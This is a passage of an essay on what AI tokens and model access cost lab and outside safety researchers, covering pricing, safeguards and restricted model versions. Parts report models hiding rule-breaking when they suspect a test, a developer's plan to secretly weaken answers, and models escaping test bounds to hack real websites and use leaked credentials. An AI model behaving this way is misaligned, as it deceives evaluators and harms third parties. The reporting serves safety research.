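The SemiAnalysis panel also said that Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt had risen from about $16 million last year to more than $60 million. Anthropic therefore gave up almost four times as much revenue as before for each megawatt it set aside for research in 2026. The shortage probably also helps explain the low m, since a developer can charge far more than its running cost when customers compete for limited capacity. If so, the lab's tokens look cheapest relative to the retail price when using them costs it the most in lost sales.

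Even in a shortage, q is probably well below one. Customers use less at night and at weekends, when automated researchers can work just as well. The sales a lab gives up are also often discounted. If the next customer would have paid half the list price, a lab with an m of 0.3 loses 20 cents of profit on each list-price dollar, rather than the 70 cents the formula gives.

The shortage could also end. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes its suppliers billions while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, though the SemiAnalysis panel thought Anthropic could drop some of the contracts at 90 days' notice. If demand fell short, the lab's chips would sit idle, and extra tokens for its researchers would cost little more than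 the electricity, far less than m, which includes the cost of the chips. Competition would probably lower list prices too, but perhaps not as quickly.

Nardo, by contrast, expects GPUs to become more valuable and the best models more expensive, because newer models need more computing to train and to run.

### Usage at API prices is not spending

A lab that reports its staff's token use may value the tokens at API prices, which differ from what the lab spent to produce them. Suppose a lab says that one of its researchers used $1 million of tokens in a year. That is the right figure for the volume ratio, and an outside group without a discount would have to pay $1 million to match it. But producing the tokens cost the lab between $150,000 and $600,000, depending on m, so a policymaker who quotes the $1 million as the lab's investment in safety could overstate it by a factor of almost seven.

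List price is also an unreliable guide to what large customers pay. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) estimates that Meta, which buys Claude for its staff, spends at least $50,000 a year per employee "at list price". A buyer that size has probably negotiated a lower price.

Even an estimate based on list prices can be far off, depending on which price it uses. Huang and colleagues describe a leaderboard at Meta whose heaviest user used about 280 billion tokens in 30 days. At $3 per million tokens, that is $840,000. But agents mostly reread text, and developers have generally charged about a tenth of the normal price for reread tokens. If nearly all the tokens were reread, the bill would be closer to $84,000.

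### Rate limits and the nine agents

A team with enough money may still not get tokens when it wants them, because developers usually set rate limits per minute and sort customers into usage tiers. A new customer typically starts with low limits and a monthly spending cap, and moves up a tier after spending more.

Rate and spending limits could hold up an outside group repeating the April weak-teacher study, in which nine agents worked 800 hours in five days. Suppose each agent calls the model twice a minute and each call sends 50,000 tokens of instructions, code and earlier results, of which 1,500 are new. Together they send 900,000 tokens a minute. If the group's tier allows 450,000, the agents work at half speed and the study takes ten days. At full speed and $4 an hour per agent, they would spend about $640 a day, so a monthly limit of $1,000 would stop them during the second day.

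The nonprofit wouldn't often hit this limit, since the three or so agents it can keep running would send only 300,000 tokens a minute at the same pace. Limits matter when a group wants to do a lot at once, for example to test a new model in the week before a decision about it. A lab can move capacity to its own team for that week, while an outside group has to ask for a higher limit from a company that may be short of chips.

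### Discounts open to anyone

Prompt caching is the most important discount for agents. The developer stores the text from one call and charges much less to read it again on the next call. At Sonnet's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the example agent, which writes 500 tokens per call, costs about $19 an hour without caching and about $3 with cached text at a tenth of the price. The lower figure is close to the $4 that Chen and colleagues reported, so theirs probably already includes the discount. Caching can also help with rate limits. If the developer doesn't count cached text toward the limit, the nine agents send only 27,000 tokens a minute.

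Batch processing has usually cost half the list price, but results can take up to a day. It works well for judging finished transcripts, since nothing else has to wait for the results. Most agent work can't use it, because an agent needs the result of each step before it can take the next.

Subscriptions can be by far the cheapest option. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) draws on a SemiAnalysis experiment from June 2026 in which a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan provided about $14,000 of tokens a month, at API prices, before it hit its limits. Five researchers with one plan each would pay $12,000 a year and could in theory use $840,000 of tokens. Even a quarter of that, $210,000, is more than twice what the nonprofit's whole budget buys at list price.

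Generous subscription limits do not prove that the list price is almost all markup, as CodeSOTA takes them to. A developer can offer such limits because most subscribers come nowhere near them. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic documentation that puts average Claude Code use at $150 to $250 per developer per month. The developer would probably lose money on a group that ran its plans at the limit every day, and it could tighten the limits at any time. Subscriptions also generally work through the developer's own apps. They suit a researcher who wants help with reading and coding, but thousands of automated Petri audits would normally have to go through the API.

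### Selling to safety groups without a markup

The value of the no-markup sale that Nardo suggests depends on m, the ratio of running cost to retail price. If m is 0.6, the nonprofit's $100,000 would buy tokens that now cost $167,000, raising its agent-hours from 25,000 to about 42,000. It would get about 83,000 agent-hours if m is 0.3 and about 167,000 if m is 0.15.

The lab would recover its running cost, so it would lose money only on tokens it could have sold to someone else. At an m of 0.3, this loss would be at most $233,000 a year for a group the size of the nonprofit, or about $23 million for a hundred such groups. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion. Labs can easily afford this, and the obstacles are more practical.

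Selling at running cost raises two problems. The first is deciding what running cost means. A lab could count the average cost of its chips or the much higher cost of the short-term capacity it has to buy for extra work, and in a shortage it could argue that the list price is the true cost. The second is that selling at cost would reveal the markup, m, which labs would rather hide from competitors and from customers who want a better deal. A fixed discount, such as 70% off the list price, would avoid both problems, and donated credits could have much the same effect. With either approach, rate limits would have to rise too, or groups could not use the extra tokens.

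Philanthropists would still have to pay the running cost, which could grow a lot if Nardo is right about GPUs. Nardo suggests that funders who expect to spend most of their money on computing invest now in computing and in assets that track its price, so that their funds grow when their bills do. If that isn't enough, groups could ask labs or governments for subsidies. Nardo thinks they would have a stronger case if they already had access and could show what the AI labour had achieved.

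How much the nonprofit benefits depends on the work it chooses. The 60 small-model problems it could take on in a year need about $58,000 of tokens. At an m of 0.3, those tokens would cost about $17,000, and the $41,000 saved would nearly cover the GPU time for one week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model.

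## Set falling token prices against rising token use

The markup determines how many more tokens a lab gets for its money at a given time. Over a year, token prices and token use both change far more than the markup does. Whether cheaper tokens help teams with less money depends on what each team does with the savings.

### How fast a given level of ability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. They found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks that cover mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. Pricing the score instead of the token matters because a model with cheap tokens may need many of them.

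One of the benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times cheaper.

The 13-fold figure averages very different rates. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for maths and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. The rate varies even more with the age of the achievement. The price of a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

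An outside group can therefore save a lot by waiting. At the early rate, work that needs a brand-new level of ability costs about a third as much three months later, but a group that waits that long works three months behind a lab that had the ability from the start.

Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and they caution against treating their numbers as exact. None of their five benchmarks covers software or research, where an agent may work for days. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, so even the same organisation's figures have changed a good deal.

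In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated a lower rate of price decline, 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When they included every model, prices fell only about half as fast. Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On GPQA Diamond, they fell 31-fold a year for the top band of scores and 1.7-fold for the bottom band. The average was similar on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks that is the closest of these tests to an automated researcher's work, but that estimate has a wide margin of error because it rests on only 21 price points.

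Other estimates are both higher and lower than this. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) uses measured costs per task and puts the fall at about thirtyfold in a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted it for quality using benchmark scores, and found that prices only about halved each year. Some of the difference probably comes from which models are counted. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid.

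Zhu's result is also fragile. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination (models may have seen the questions in training) hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the yearly rate by about two thirds. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because token use by reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, grew faster than token prices fell.

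### The newest models stay expensive

Most of these savings come from switching to newer, cheaper models. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, their posted prices fell only about 10% a year.

Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The drop came partly from price cuts, including an 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, and partly from firms moving to cheaper models. The frontier models' share of use dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month. Average prices jumped when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, then declined. Since June, Anthropic's average price has not dropped much below 90 cents,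 while OpenAI's has kept falling.

A research team that always wants the strongest model misses much of the benefit of falling token prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question.

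### What OpenAI's researchers use

Labs rarely publish how much AI their own researchers use, but OpenAI did in September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher's daily use of coding agents was worth more than $600 at API prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

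The rise was sudden. An unsigned summary, *OpenAI Researchers Consume Up to $7,000 Daily in AI Coding Tokens*, gives the July median as $162. OpenAI's text has no July figure, but $162 is probably right, because Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes a line on the accompanying chart that stays at about $150 to $165 into July and then climbs steeply to roughly $600. On the same chart, the median was near zero in February and about $50 in April. Willison's best guess is that in late July staff got the model later sold as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model nearly quadrupled use within weeks, and cheaper tokens had little to do with it.

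Use kept growing after that. In October, Emberson (2026) fitted the trend for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, though this may describe fewer people than the $7,000 figure does. Monthly doubling would multiply use 4,096-fold in a year, so growth must slow down soon.

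The $600 figure is hard to apply to safety research because OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and gives no separate figure for safety staff. Some of the fastest growth was in technical help and in monitoring training runs, which a five-person nonprofit needs much less. Token use also doesn't measure research output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't expect research to speed up as much as token use has.

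However, a total estimated from the median would be too low. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 of tokens a day and the next 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940, even if everyone else uses nothing.

Dividing that average by 3.1 agent-days, or about 25 agent-hours, gives at least $38 for each hour an agent runs. The nonprofit's 25,000 agent-hours, at $4 each, come to 20 hours per researcher per working day. So it could run its agents for almost as many hours per researcher as OpenAI does, but each of OpenAI's hours costs far more. OpenAI's agents may use more expensive models, or read and write far more text in an hour. The Sol agent that spent $3,000 in two days, about $60 an hour, was working in a similar way.

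There seems to be no comparable count for outside safety researchers. METR's speedrun budgets covered whole experiments, including GPUs, so they are a poor guide to a researcher's ordinary daily spending. Business spending is a rough guide to heavy use outside the labs. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of firms spend about $7,200 per employee a month on AI, or about $345 a working day, and they cut that by nearly 10% in August while OpenAI's use was soaring. The average Claude Code user spends $7 to $12 a working day, according to the Anthropic figure cited earlier. The nonprofit's $20,000 per researcher works out to $80 a working day, which is well above that average but far below $600.

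### Why the price cancels out

Over 250 working days, five lab researchers at $600 a day each use $750,000 of tokens at list prices. The nonprofit has $100,000, so the lab's token volume is 7.5 times as large.

The ratio was much lower a few months before. At April's $50 a day, the lab team would have used $62,500 in a year, less than the nonprofit's budget. At July's $162, it would have used about $200,000, twice that budget. Using August's average of at least $940 instead of the median, the ratio is about 12 or more, and for five people at the 90th percentile it is almost 90.

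To find out what a price fall does to the ratio, let P be the list price per token, B the outside team's budget and S what the lab spends, at running cost, on its team's tokens. The outside team gets B/P tokens. The lab's running cost per token is m × P, where m is the ratio of running cost to list price, so its team gets S/(m × P). Dividing one by the other gives

*volume ratio = S / (m × B)*

If m is 0.3, the lab spends $225,000 to produce its $750,000 of tokens, and the ratio is 225,000 / (0.3 × 100,000) = 7.5 for any price P, as long as both budgets stay the same.

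A price cut does narrow the ratio if it comes out of the developer's markup. If competition pushed m from 0.3 to 0.6 and the lab spent the same, the ratio would halve to 3.75. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate this effect from technical progress, which they measured by the fall in open-weight prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price can't rise far above the cost of running it. Closed-model prices had fallen only slightly faster. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest share of the fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms and a further share to better hardware, both of which also make tokens cheaper for the lab.

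The lab's spending is unlikely to stay fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the lab team's share of that computing stays the same, S grows at the same rate, and the ratio would be between 22 and 30 a year from now. The nonprofit would need $300,000 to $400,000 next year to keep the ratio at 7.5. Labs are also hiring, which would spread the computing over more people, so these estimates may be somewhat too pessimistic.

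The lab's advantage in results probably grows more slowly than its advantage in tokens. In METR's speedrun, each doubling of spending brought a similar gain. A ratio of 7.5 is about three doublings and a ratio of 30 is about five. If safety research had the same kind of returns, quadrupling the lab's token advantage from 7.5 to 30 would increase its advantage in results by about two thirds.

### Projects of a fixed size

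Cheaper tokens close the gap for projects whose token use stays the same. If the $18,000 that the April weak-teacher study cost had all gone on tokens, the nonprofit could afford 5 such projects a year and the lab team 41. If tokens cost a thirteenth as much, each project would cost about $1,400, and the nonprofit could afford 72 and the lab team 541. The ratio is roughly the same, but if only 30 projects are worth doing, the lab team could do them all before the price fell, and now the nonprofit can too.

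GPU time changes this result because it gets cheaper much more slowly than tokens. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If half of the $18,000 is GPU time that each team has to pay for, then after a year the tokens cost about $700 and the GPU time about $6,000. The nonprofit can then afford 14 projects at $6,700 each.

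The table repeats the calculation for the different estimates of how fast tokens get cheaper.

| Fall in token prices over a year | Projects the nonprofit affords if all the cost is tokens | If half is GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | 5 | 6 |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 11 | 9 |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 27 | 12 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 72 | 14 |
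| 30-fold (CatalystNeuro) | 166 | 15 |

Which estimate is right matters a great deal if a project's only cost is tokens, but much less if half the cost is GPU time, because even free tokens would then raise the number only to 16.

A group willing to wait can still do every project on the list. At these rates, the nonprofit can afford 24 of the half-GPU projects in the second year and 36 in the third, enough for all 30. If tokens were only 18% of the April study's cost, as guessed earlier, it couldn't afford all 30 until the fourth year. These dates assume that GPU rents follow the price of chips. Epoch AI notes that chips have improved in spurts, with almost no gain until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling. A shortage could also keep rents high even when chips improve.

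Falling token prices don't always make safety work cheaper, because the work can also grow. A fixed set of Petri tests, run with the same auditor, gets cheaper every year. But if the target is a new model that is better at noticing tests, an outside group may also need a new model as the auditor and longer conversations, and it would then pay the frontier price again. Among outside work, replications, regression tests and experiments on small models probably gain most from cheaper tokens.

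### Whether the best agents are getting dearer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that the cost of AI agents is rising along with their abilities. He attributes this partly to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and, in his view, improves models mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. To get the improvement, users have to pay for the extra reasoning every time they use the model. If he is right, this is a serious problem for outside groups, which pay list price for every token.

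The rising benchmark costs in *The Price of Progress* and Zhu's finding about completed tasks both fit Ord's argument, but both depend on which tasks the agent is doing. A task that takes a person a week costs more than one that takes an hour, whether a person or an agent does it, so an agent that takes on longer tasks will cost more to run even if it is better value. The useful measure is the agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same result.

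METR's expenditure horizon is the budget below which an agent is better value than a person. On the speedrun, it rose from $0 for the older models to as much as $3,300 for the newer ones. Newer agents were therefore better value than people over a wider range of budgets, although their price per hour may well have risen.

Epoch AI argues instead that a high price for a new ability doesn't last, because developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, and the cost of a given ability then falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also warns that small imitators tend to be more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the fall in cost may be partly an illusion, and that models below a certain size may be unable to work as general agents. Brittleness could matter a lot for outside safety groups, because an auditor that fails on unfamiliar cases will miss the behaviour it is looking for.

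Ord and Epoch AI could both be right. The newest capabilities can get more expensive every year while last year's get cheaper. The rise would hardly affect a group that can wait a year, but a group that has to evaluate a new model in the month of its release can't wait for prices to fall.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka forecast that users would be priced out of the best AI coding tools. A year later, some companies have run into roughly that problem. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped staff use, and that Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks. Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg that firms were setting defaults that steer employees away from frontier models. Meanwhile, the median OpenAI researcher was using tokens worth $150,000 a year.

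Heavy API use has become too expensive, but a subscription still avoids much of that expense. The ChatGPT Pro plan in the June experiment allowed about $670 of tokens per working day, more than the median OpenAI researcher was using in August. If each of the nonprofit's researchers had a plan, they could roughly match that median user in reading, coding and supervising a few agents by hand, as long as the limits stayed that high. Paleka's forecast fits large automated searches and audits much better than it fits this work. Those searches and audits have to go through the API, where the $88,000 left after paying for the plans buys each researcher about $70 of tokens a day.

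## Check for blocked requests and model versions outsiders cannot get

So far we have assumed that the nonprofit can spend its $100,000 on any work it chooses, but public models refuse some requests. A developer that blocks a request at $10 per million tokens will block it at $1 too. Labs also keep versions of their models that they don't sell, so lower prices don't give outsiders access to them.

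### What Anthropic blocks in Claude Fable

Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented case of safeguards hindering research. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for certain topics in Fable sessions, and when one triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In its launch post, Anthropic named three such topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic admitted that it had made the blocks stricter than ideal to launch sooner. Most questions about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8, as did some harmless requests on other subjects. Anthropic said the classifiers trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

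Anthropic described a fourth block only in its *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, and left it out of the launch post. The block covers "frontier LLM development", such as pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It expected the block to have no effect on the vast majority of AI research.

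At first, users would not have known when this block applied. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic planned to make the answers subtly worse without telling anyone. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling". He objected less to the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights.

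Secretly weakening a model's answers does more damage to research than openly refusing requests. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer has held it back, and has reason to doubt the good answers too. One outside researcher worried about silent sabotage and stopped using Fable for work on model architectures. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026), and by June 11 it had replaced the hidden restriction with a visible handover to Opus.

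Anthropic's own apps automatically switch a blocked request to another model. Through the API, which automated researchers use, a blocked request fails and returns a reason unless the developer has set up a fallback. This matters for agents that work unattended for days. If each hour of work had an independent 5% chance of hitting a block, an agent on a 48-hour run would hit at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^48, or about 91%. In practice, blocks cluster by subject, so one project may hit none while another hits them all day. An agent without a fallback may get stuck, while one with a fallback finishes the job on a mix of two models, so its results don't measure what Fable can do alone.

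On Prime Intellect's optimiser task, Fable 5 got about twice as far as Opus 4.8, so a team that has to use Opus 4.8 because its Fable requests are blocked might make half the progress. Fable worked on a training algorithm for over a week in that task, which suggests that the block on AI research is fairly narrow, unless Prime Intellect had special access.

### What outside researchers ran into

Nardo's forecast about safeguards rested partly on not having seen any outside safety researcher complain about refusals. The replies to *Model access for third-parties* contained several complaints. A researcher in AI control, which studies how to keep a model safe even if it is trying to misbehave, wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue", even on Opus 4.8, and that Fable's safeguards caused problems for a broader range of work. Control experiments often ask a model to attempt sabotage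 or evade monitoring, and these requests probably look like attacks to a classifier. A METR staff member wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for METR's ability to measure AI research skills.

Some refusals had no obvious link to danger. A researcher at Forethought, which works on strategy for the arrival of advanced AI, ran into them "reasonably often" in about five days of reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. Another researcher found that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even on toy models. But someone doing interpretability work on small networks, some of them untrained, used about two million tokens without being blocked.

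These are only a few anecdotes from Fable's first weeks on sale, but they suggest that Anthropic's 5% figure, an average over all Fable users, is a poor guide for a safety team. One team's rate could be close to zero or high enough to make the model useless.

Nardo also thought lab staff might face safeguards of their own, because labs worry about rogue employees and misaligned models. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. According to *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters in September that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models inside the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models were running without the usual safeguards when the models broke into other companies' systems during security tests. But those were tests of hacking skill, so they are weak evidence about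 the tools that a lab's safety researchers use every day.

Anthropic has changed Fable's rules several times. The model was withdrawn in June and returned in July with an extra cyber classifier, which Anthropic said blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August the company loosened the biology rules and cut the number of blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use Fable for their research.

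The September version, Fable 5.1, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version reports fewer false alarms than at the June launch, though the classifiers still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. With Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to use Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

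All of these changes concern cybersecurity and biology. One reader replying to Nardo knew of no similar programme for AI research, and it is unclear whether the AI-research block still applies to Fable 5.2. At $8 per million tokens read, Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5, but the lower price doesn't help with blocked requests. A safety team should therefore run a sample of its own tasks before building a year's budget around the model.

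Other labs filter their public models too. OpenAI runs classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol that monitor the model's internal activity in sensitive fields and can stop an answer partway through.

How much the nonprofit loses depends on its work. The agents in Chen and colleagues' main experiments ran on Opus 4.8, the model that Fable 5 originally fell back to. So even if Fable 5 blocks all 60 small-model problems a year, the nonprofit can still run them at about the same cost and loses only the benefit of a better model. A team working on control can't always fall back on Opus 4.8, because it blocks some of that work too.

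### Versions that are not for sale

A team that wants to study a frontier model needs more than unblocked answers. Labs can examine their models in ways that the public versions generally don't allow. The table gives one safety question for each kind of access.

| What lab staff can use | A safety question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | How much could the model help someone make a biological weapon if its refusals failed? |
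| Intermediate training checkpoints | At what stage of training did a bad habit appear? |
| Fine-tuning | When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, does it lack the skill or is it holding back? |
| Control over the start of a reply | If the model has already begun to do something harmful, does it carry on? |
| Internal activations | Does the model recognise a test without mentioning it? |
| Full reasoning | Did the model break a rule on purpose or by mistake? |

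Outsiders can get most of these from an open-weight model, but the answers may not apply to the models that labs deploy.

Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 in its expert biology trials. An outside biologist who put the same questions to Fable 5 at launch would mostly have received answers from Opus 4.8 and so measured the wrong model.

Several of the other items matter because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing passages that speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions (breaking rules and hiding it) from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test of o3 could therefore miss nearly half of its covert behaviour, and an outside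 group that can't edit the reasoning could not measure how much it was missing.

Written reasoning can also leave out a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, but its internal activations showed signs of this 6.5% of the time. Apollo, which had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that it talked about being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Without activations, an evaluator can't easily tell whether such a model notices tests less often or just mentions them less.

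Fine-tuning also takes money and equipment. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them to be as dangerous as it could, to see what a malicious user might achieve. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it because few groups outside the big labs have the infrastructure.

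Some questions need checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of a training run, as well as fine-tuning. One is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, meaning whatever scores its answers during training. Graders usually reward what users want, so good behaviour doesn't show which of them the model is trying to please. A team could test this by fine-tuning checkpoints from one run to believe that their grader rewards one thing and their users want another. If later checkpoints chose what the grader rewards more often than earlier ones did, training had probably pushed them that way.

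An outside group with only the finished model could find out which side the model takes, but not whether reinforcement learning moved it there, even if the group were allowed to train it further.

### Who gets more than the public version

A few evaluators get more than paying customers. METR (2026) received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and the version without safeguards for its June evaluation. Anthropic has let METR test each new Mythos model before release. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5, and they weren't hard enough to find the limit of its abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR got ten business days of API access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. For Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, METR again had API access and some company information. It refers readers to a separate assessment that drew on much more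 internal information.

This access has conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, though METR approved the final text. OpenAI said in its 2025 account that outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and its sample contract treats the output of unreleased models as confidential. A group that finds something alarming therefore needs the company's written approval before it can publish.

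Apollo's access differs from one lab to another. In reply to Nardo's post, a researcher confirmed that Apollo had no access to a version of Fable without the AI-research classifiers. Outsiders may not hear if that changes, because evaluators don't always disclose their access. The METR staff member wasn't sure what the policy allowed them to reveal. Some people in the discussion thought evaluators should stay quiet, since news of special access might attract hackers or prompt other groups to pester the labs. Others thought it was very bad if evaluators had agreed not to complain in public. A funder who wants to know what access a group has should probably ask the group.

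The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, offers some support. Under one clause, evaluation teams should get adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only one. Developers may consider security risks when deciding what is adequate. Apollo describes a related provision on reasoning and activations as applying to a developer's own evaluators, which would leave outsiders with a weaker claim. In May 2026, Apollo asked governments to define the standard more clearly and companies to give outside evaluators access equivalent to what their own evaluators had used, unless they could show that this was unnecessary.

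The clause would help the five-person nonprofit very little, even if read generously. It covers evaluating a model's risks, so it gives no right to use an unrestricted model as a research assistant. A lab would also have to choose the nonprofit as an evaluator first.

### Security, secrets and vetted access

Labs have good reasons to hold these versions back. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers develop chemical or biological weapons. Labs also want to protect trade secrets. Rivals could train their own models on the full reasoning of a lab's model, and its activations and checkpoints might reveal how the lab built it.

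Outside evaluators have also had accidents, two of which OpenAI (2026) described in August. The UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills on a simulated network, with the cyber classifiers off and internet access deliberately on. It had specified which systems were out of bounds but not how the agents could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol registered accounts with outside internet services and used a login token that another lab's agent had left in public. In the other, it put a server containing attack code on the public internet, although the attack didn't work. The institute noticed the activity on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, and contained it within about an hour.

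The other accident happened at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, so a model broke into the real one and used login details it found there. Irregular paused the tests. OpenAI then said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

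These accidents are a reason for better isolation, but they don't show that outsiders are especially careless. According to Gioino, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing, and Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests. All of these accidents happened in hacking tests where models could reach the internet. Most research on activations or training checkpoints doesn't involve attacking anything and could run on offline machines.

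A reader who replied to Nardo argued that labs could safely give access to a small number of vetted outsiders. If a lab adds outsiders equal to a fifth of the employees who already have access, the argument goes, the risk need not rise much. A rough calculation makes this easier to judge. Suppose *N* employees have access, *n* outsiders join them, and each outsider is *k* times as likely as an employee to leak or misuse the model. Then

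*increase in risk = k × n / N*

Adding outsiders equal to a fifth of the staff would raise the risk by 20% if they are as trustworthy as employees and by 40% if they are twice as risky, which isn't negligible. But safety groups are small. Under the same assumptions, fifty vetted researchers alongside 1,000 employees would add 5% to 10%, and the five-person nonprofit alone would add 0.5% to 1%. The calculation leaves out accidents like the ones in August, which depend more on the kind of test than on the number of people.

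The same reader expected labs to become more willing to give outsiders access over time. As models get more dangerous, labs will want to rely less on trusting their employees, so they will need systems that are safe even for people they don't fully trust. Outsiders could then use the same systems at little extra cost.

Anthropic already vets organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences before it gives them Mythos, and it could use much of the same process to give safety groups unblocked answers. Letting outsiders fine-tune models and use activations would take more work. Apollo suggests that they could do this inside protected, isolated environments, which labs would have to start building now.

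## Measure the delay between internal use and public release

Vetting would mostly help outsiders with models that have already come out, because outsiders can't buy any version of a lab's newest model during the release lag.

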